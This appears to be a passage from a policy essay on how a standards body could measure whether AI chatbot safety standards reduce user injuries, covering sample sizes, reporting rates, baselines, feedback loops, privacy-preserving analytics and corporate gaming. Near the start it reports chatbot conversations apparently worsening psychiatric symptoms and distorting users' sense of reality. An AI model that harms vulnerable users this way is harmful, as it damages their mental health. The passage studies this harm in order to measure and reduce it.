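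Conversely, an entire study can be logged as one incident, as the OECD's incident monitor did with a Danish study in its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). According to PsyPost, the researchers searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. Futurism reports that they judged chatbot use seemed to have worsened symptoms in dozens of patients. The OECD entry describes chatbot use as a direct cause of the harm, but Aarhus University's *New research* stresses that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

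Health records are still the kind of outside evidence the body needs, because they cover what happens after a conversation ends. But they include only the cases that staff write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks such notes became more common partly because staff became more aware of chatbots, and that many cases went unrecorded.

Sharma and colleagues offer a better model for definitions. They rated 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 on a written scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, with examples for each level, and published rates with confidence intervals. They found potential for severe distortion of reality in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

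An AI model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a weaker check than it seems, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. For a standard about severe harm, the developer should report how many severe cases the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it rates as severe.

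Single conversations may also be too small a unit for measuring some harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users who become delusional or suicidal tend to do so gradually, over days or weeks. For such harms, the body should follow users for a set period and count how many are harmed.

### How many conversations it takes

To compare a group covered by the standard with one that is not, an analyst can use a standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each group:

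n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the injury rate without the standard, 2 per million, and p₂ is the rate with it, 1.5 per million. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real cut of this size. Each group would need about 110 million conversations.

At that size, the analyst would expect about 220 injuries in one group and 165 in the other. The gap of 55 is 2.8 times the typical chance variation in the difference, about 20. Precision depends on the number of injuries, so an analyst who looked only at medical conversations would have far fewer records to read but would still need about 385 injuries in total.

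Large effects are much easier to find. The analyst would need 24 million conversations in each group if the standard halved the injury rate, and about 3 billion if it cut the rate by 5%.

Sharma and colleagues conservatively assume that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At that rate, it would have enough conversations for both groups in just over two days, although discovering the injuries would take longer. A developer with a million conversations a day would need seven months.

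All this assumes the body learns of every injury. If it learns of only one in ten, the observed rates fall to 0.2 and 0.15 per million, and each group needs 1.1 billion conversations. The smaller developer would then need six years, and would probably have replaced the model many times by then.

A change in the reporting rate is a bigger problem than a low rate. Suppose the standard cuts injuries by 25%, from 220 to 165 per 110 million conversations, but its publicity raises the reporting rate from 10% to 15%. Reports would then rise by 12.5%, from 22 to about 25, and a body that counted only reports would conclude that the standard had failed.

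To correct for this, the body has to find some injuries independently. Suppose hospitals in a few cities ask injured patients about chatbots and find 50 relevant cases, 5 of which had also been reported. The estimated reporting rate is 10%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the hospitals would have to find about 680 cases before the standard and another 680 after it, far more than the 385 injuries the main comparison needs. The body would do better to use the hospital cases as the outcome and keep the reports for early warning.

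### When nothing has happened

A developer may say that its system has caused no known injuries. How much this proves depends on how many uses the developer has checked. If the true injury rate per use is p, the chance of seeing no injuries in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no injuries occur in n uses, the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

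A developer that found no injuries in 1.5 million conversations could therefore rule out a rate above 2 per million, but only if it would have found every injury. If it would have found only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as 20 per million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a report of no harm. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people say they have had no burglary with one where only 10% have answered.

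Drug regulators already take this view of voluntary reports. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise companies to use the rule of three rather than reporting rates to estimate how often a side effect occurs if it was discovered only after the drug went on sale.

### Baselines, staggered starts and written forecasts

The baseline should cover at least a year, so that it includes every season, and it should begin before the body announces the standard. Developers may change their systems as soon as they see a draft, so a baseline that starts after the announcement would include some of the standard's effect and make the standard look less effective than it is.

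Staggered start dates create a comparison group without permanently exempting anyone. The body could randomly assign users to come under the standard in January, May or September. Until September, analysts could compare users under the standard with those still waiting for it. Randomizing developers would work less well, because a handful of companies account for most use and differ in many ways. But some standards govern how a company trains its model, and the company would have to run two models to divide its users. For these standards, the body may have to settle for different start dates across companies or countries.

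The forecast should state the size of the effect, when it should appear, and what side effects the body will look for. For the medical standard, the forecast might be a 25% fall in injuries within six months, with no more than a 2% rise in refusals of harmless medical questions. Drug companies already write plans of this sort. Methoxyflurane is an inhaled painkiller for emergency patients, and *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of whether it harms the liver. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients on the drug, enough to conclude that the rate of liver problems was below 2.4 per 1,000 if none had any. They expected a few cases, so they added two comparison groups, one of similar size from the same period and one of 10,000 patients from a different period.

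### Moves to where the rule does not apply

A standard-setter needs records from both sides of a threshold to see whether companies are avoiding it. Tuttle could detect the cluster of crack cases at 280 grams because the files also covered smaller amounts. AI laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation yield little information about the models just below it. A standard-setter could ask developers to register any model trained with at least a tenth of the threshold amount.

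Some avoidance would not show up as a cluster of models just below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model with less training: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers. With more computation per answer, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴. That is one hundredth of the threshold in California's law, so the standard-setter would also have to test what smaller models can do.

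Users also get around rules. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, Google searches for VPNs rose sharply in Italy and fell back when the ban ended, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that use of Tor, an anonymity network, was higher in Italy on the first working day after the ban began than it estimated it would have been without the ban. Both studies used the ban to measure ChatGPT's effect on productivity, and users who got around it made that effect look smaller.

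If the people who leave are the ones most at risk, the injury rate instead overstates the standard's benefit. Suppose 10% of users suffer half of the injuries, and all of them switch to a chatbot that the standard doesn't cover, where their risk stays the same. Among everyone else, the standard cuts injuries by 25%. If all users have the same number of conversations, the injury rate at the covered developers falls by 58%, but total injuries fall by only 12.5%. The body would need data from the other chatbot to measure the change in total injuries.

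### Alerts that prevent their own outcomes

Many safeguards predict a harm so that someone can prevent it. When prevention works, the prediction looks wrong, as with the forecasts of hospital readmissions that Fybish and Susnjak describe. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns doctors when the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is about to drop. The more effective the treatment, the less accurate the model appears.

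Suppose a chatbot company flags 1,000 users a month as having a 20% chance of harming themselves, and a crisis worker contacts each of them. The contact reduces the number who harm themselves from 200 to 100. A reviewer sees 100 cases among 1,000 people and adjusts the system to predict a 10% risk for such users. If the company contacts only people with a predicted risk above 15%, it stops contacting them, and the next month 200 people harm themselves.

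Retraining can also entrench a mistake. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors refuse a form of life support to patients when a model predicts a less than 10% chance of survival. They refuse it to a patient with a prediction of 9%, who dies. When engineers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction for similar patients falls to zero, even if better equipment could by then save some of them.

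A model's accuracy after release is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps or harms. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can cause harm while staying just as accurate, and that a decline in its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that using it helped.

At a minimum, the developer should log each alert, what people did about it and what followed. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a monitoring method that accounts for treatment. They warn that ignoring treatment may produce more false alarms about a model's performance, partly because the patients doctors leave untreated mostly have low predicted risk.

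The strongest check is to assign whole hospitals or wards at random to use the model or not, and compare what happens to patients. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A chatbot company could run a similar trial in weeks. Withholding help from people at high risk would be wrong, but the company could vary at random whether it contacts people close to the cut-off, or which of two kinds of help it offers.

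### A procedure for revising the standard

**When to review.** ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021) suggests earlier reviews where technology changes quickly, where the first estimates of costs and benefits were uncertain, or where people have trouble complying. It suggests later reviews where administrative costs are high or people have made investments that rely on the rule. It also lets an agency set only the first date and choose the next at each review, which suits AI better than a permanent cycle. For the medical standard, the first review could come when analysts have confirmed 385 injuries or after a year, whichever comes first. If the year ends first, the body should publish the range of effects that the data can't rule out.

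**What triggers an early review.** Suppose a developer has 100 million conversations a quarter and the body expects 200 injuries. It could call a review at 243 injuries, three standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would set off this trigger less than once a century. If the true rate rose by 25%, the count would reach the trigger in about two quarters out of three. If only one injury in ten were reported, the body would expect 20 reports and set the trigger at 34, and the same 25% rise would set it off in only about one quarter in 20. Triggers based on reports are therefore useful mainly for detecting sudden, large changes. The most severe events should prompt an investigation regardless of the count.

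The people who assess the evidence should be separate from those who decide on the standard, as they were in all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified. Keeping the same assessors for each review would build expertise, while appointing new ones would bring in other viewpoints. ACUS suggests that agencies can combine these approaches. It also recommends publishing the data in a form that lets outsiders repeat the analysis. Because evidence often goes unused, the standard-setter should have a deadline, perhaps 90 days after the assessment, to keep, amend or withdraw the standard and give its reasons.

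**How to amend.** *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes that staff at banks and other financial firms write down each proposed change as a hypothesis and test it on replayed or synthetic data. The firm would adopt the change only with evidence, the approval of a named owner, checks for new faults and a plan for reversing it. The proposal has no results from practice yet, but a standards body could copy it with little effort.

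*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends treating first rules as informed hypotheses and adding sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless someone renews it. Automatic expiry suits a burdensome rule against a common harm, because it forces someone to look at the evidence. It is dangerous for rules against rare catastrophes, because five years without one would be almost no evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

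Before withdrawing the standard, the body could test the change by lifting it for a random group of users. Suppose the injury rate is now 1.5 per million conversations and the body will withdraw the standard only if the data rule out a rise of more than 10%. If the standard makes no difference to injuries, ruling out such a rise takes about a billion conversations in each group, roughly ten times as many as the original test. The difficulty of collecting that much data is a reason to test a standard properly at the start.

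Developers release models so often that the model will commonly change during a study. For example, Anthropic (2026) based a March report on usage from 5 to 12 February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The body should assign each user to the standard or to a comparison group, and keep them in that group when the model changes. Both groups should get the new model on the same day, and the analyst should compare the groups within each model version before combining the results.

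Suppose the new model halves injuries in both groups. Comparing the groups within each model version will still show that the standard cuts injuries by 25%, but a simple before-and-after comparison would make the cut look like 62.5%. The study will take longer, because the analyst needs twice as many conversations when injuries are half as common. If the developer can give the new model to only one group, the analyst should end the old comparison on the date of the change and begin another.

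### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and gaming

People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so a standard-setter that collected transcripts would create a serious privacy risk. It could instead send queries to AI companies and get totals back, as the FDA already does with insurers through Sentinel. AI companies have built similar tools for their own use.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, in which a language model summarises each conversation without private details and software groups similar summaries. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts, and a model then checks the remaining groups' descriptions. Staff see only the groups. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final output.

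Those protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information can be extracted from such summaries. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S, the analysis M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that one person's record hardly changes what anyone can observe, and δ is a tiny allowance for this guarantee to fail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for summarising chatbot use with this guarantee, and *SHIP* (2026) tests how well analysts can still answer questions from such summaries.

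Google has gone further in everyday use. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of permitted analyses. Sealed hardware that even the operator can't see into runs those analyses and releases only totals with noise added. Outsiders can check the published code. Some leaks remain possible, for example through the timing of the computation.

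For the medical standard, the noise would barely matter. At ε = 1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count of 220 injuries, which already varies by about 15 through chance. If the body splits the same injuries among 100 user groups, each count averages about 2, and the noise is about as large as the chance variation. The noise must also grow if one person can add many records to the count. Google's system currently protects each upload, not each person. Counting each injured person once would solve this.

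Linking conversations to outside records is harder, but Anthropic has connected survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions without staff reading the sessions. With consent, the same method could link conversations to hospital records. Only 12% of the survey respondents were women, so a panel for a safety standard would need to be more representative.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data. Publishing only the injury rate and its interval would still reveal roughly how much a product is used, because a rate of 2 per million with an interval of 13% either side implies about 110 million conversations. The standard-setter could keep each company's figures confidential and publish industry-wide rates, or it could round the published figures. Usage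 totals do not always need protecting, since Waymo already publishes its mileage.

The computing cost is modest. Tamkin and colleagues analysed 100,000 conversations for $48.81, so analysing 220 million would cost about $107,000 at 2024 prices. Checking the results would cost more. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce 22,000 false alarms, compared with at most 385 injuries. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a tenth of the time NHTSA estimates companies spend in total each year on its crash-reporting order. Smaller developers could pool their data.

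Gaming is the hardest objection to meet, because companies can use precise published rules and triggers to stay just inside the limits. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulated firms that learn from enforcement. Revising a precise rule more often left the cluster of firms at its boundary almost unchanged and reduced consumer harm by only 0.008 on the simulation's scale. A design that also took account of past conduct, inspected firms at random and checked real outcomes reduced harm by 0.025. Firms could even learn to exploit the way the regulator decides on updates. Real companies may behave differently, but the remedy is easy to adopt. The standard-setter could publish its definitions and review dates while choosing at random each quarter whose logs to audit, and compare those logs with hospital records that the companies don't control.
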